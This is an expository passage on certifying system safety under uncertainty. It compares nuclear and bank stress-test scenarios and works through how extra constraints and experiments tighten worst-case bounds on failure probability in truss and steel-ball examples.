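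Flood and earthquake scenarios depend on the site, so operators usually have more influence over them. At Fukushima Daiichi, the operator estimated tsunami heights itself, and the accuracy of those estimates limited how well the plant was protected.

Banks have a similar conflict of interest, because a bank that reports lower risks can operate with less capital. In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, writes a scenario for a severe recession and estimates how much large banks would lose. In 2024 the scenario included unemployment rising to 10% and commercial property prices falling by 40%.

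The main difference is how often the scenarios change. A reactor may operate for decades, and its owner can't rebuild the cooling system every year, so nuclear designers need stable requirements. Banks can change their investments much faster. If the scenario stayed the same, a bank could move its money into assets that do well in it and pass the test without becoming safer. Rewriting the scenario each year makes this harder, but it also makes planning harder for banks.

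Neither approach measures how likely failure is. A system that survives every required scenario can still fail in one that the regulator left out. Both industries therefore also use probability estimates.

### What is another constraint worth?

If the range of failure probabilities includes the break-even point, the decision-maker may be able to collect more information before choosing. The value of that information depends on whether it could change her decision. With only the input ranges, Jin and Sun's upper bound for the truss was 1. Adding constraints reduced it to 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of more than 11,000. Under the worst-case rule, that reduction doesn't change the decision here, because the bound is still above 10⁻⁵. Reducing the bound by another factor of nine would change the decision.

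Jin and Sun divided the range of each of four inputs into intervals and fixed the probability, mean and variance within each interval. Doubling the number of intervals from two to four cut the bound by a factor of 4.3, and doubling it again to eight cut the bound by a factor of 3.0. If every further doubling also cut it by a factor of three, 32 intervals would bring it to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, just below break-even. But the second doubling reduced the bound by a smaller factor than the first, so 32 intervals might not be enough.

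Whether new information can lower the bound also depends on which inputs it concerns. Jin and Sun's formulas suggest that little of the remaining gap comes from the four inputs for which they used only ranges, although they attribute most of it to them. These inputs include the strength and thickness of the steel, but even the weakest permitted steel under the heaviest permitted load falls about 1% short of the failure threshold they chose. Only crushing of the concrete can reach the threshold, and that depends entirely on the other four inputs, which they had already studied in detail. More measurements of the steel would therefore leave the bound unchanged, while better information about the load, the span or the concrete could lower it.

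The steel-ball example shows that the value of a constraint depends on the tolerance. Learning that the median speed is at the midpoint of its range lowers the bound from 37.9% to 30.0%. Learning the same about the angle of impact lowers it only to 36.5%. If the tolerance were 35%, only the first fact would be enough to certify the system. If it were 10%, neither would be enough.

Nobody knows the result of a measurement in advance, so Owhadi and colleagues compare the results possible if the system is safe with those possible if it is unsafe. The less the two ranges overlap, the more likely the measurement is to show whether the system is safe. In one example, a test measures the probability that the speed is in the upper half of the permitted range. With a tolerance of 10%, a safe system could give any result from 0 to 1 and an unsafe one any result up to 0.9, so only a result above 0.9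 would show that the system is safe. With a tolerance of 30%, any result above about 0.6 would show this. The test could not prove the system unsafe at either tolerance.

To decide whether a study is worth its price, the decision-maker also needs to estimate how likely each result is. Suppose she thinks a study of the concrete has a 40% chance of lowering the truss's upper bound to 5 × 10⁻⁶. With that bound she would use the system, which would be worth at least 0.5, or 0.95 under the reference distribution. The study is therefore worth between 0.2 and 0.38 to her for one building, and up to 380 if the same result applies to 1,000 buildings.

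A strict follower of the worst-case rule would never pay for this study. The class includes distributions with a failure probability above 10⁻⁵, and if one of them is true, an accurate study can't bring the bound below that level, so she would pay for the study and still refuse the system. Owhadi and colleagues ask only which experiment to run. They choose the one whose least informative result would leave the smallest gap between the upper and lower bounds. For the steel ball, this means measuring the variance of the plate's thickness first and then its mean. The method ranks experiments without assigning probabilities to their results, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth the cost.

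An experiment can also show that at least one of the assumptions behind the class is false, if it gives a result that no distribution in the class could produce. The speed test could never do this, because the safe distributions in the class allow every result from 0 to 1.
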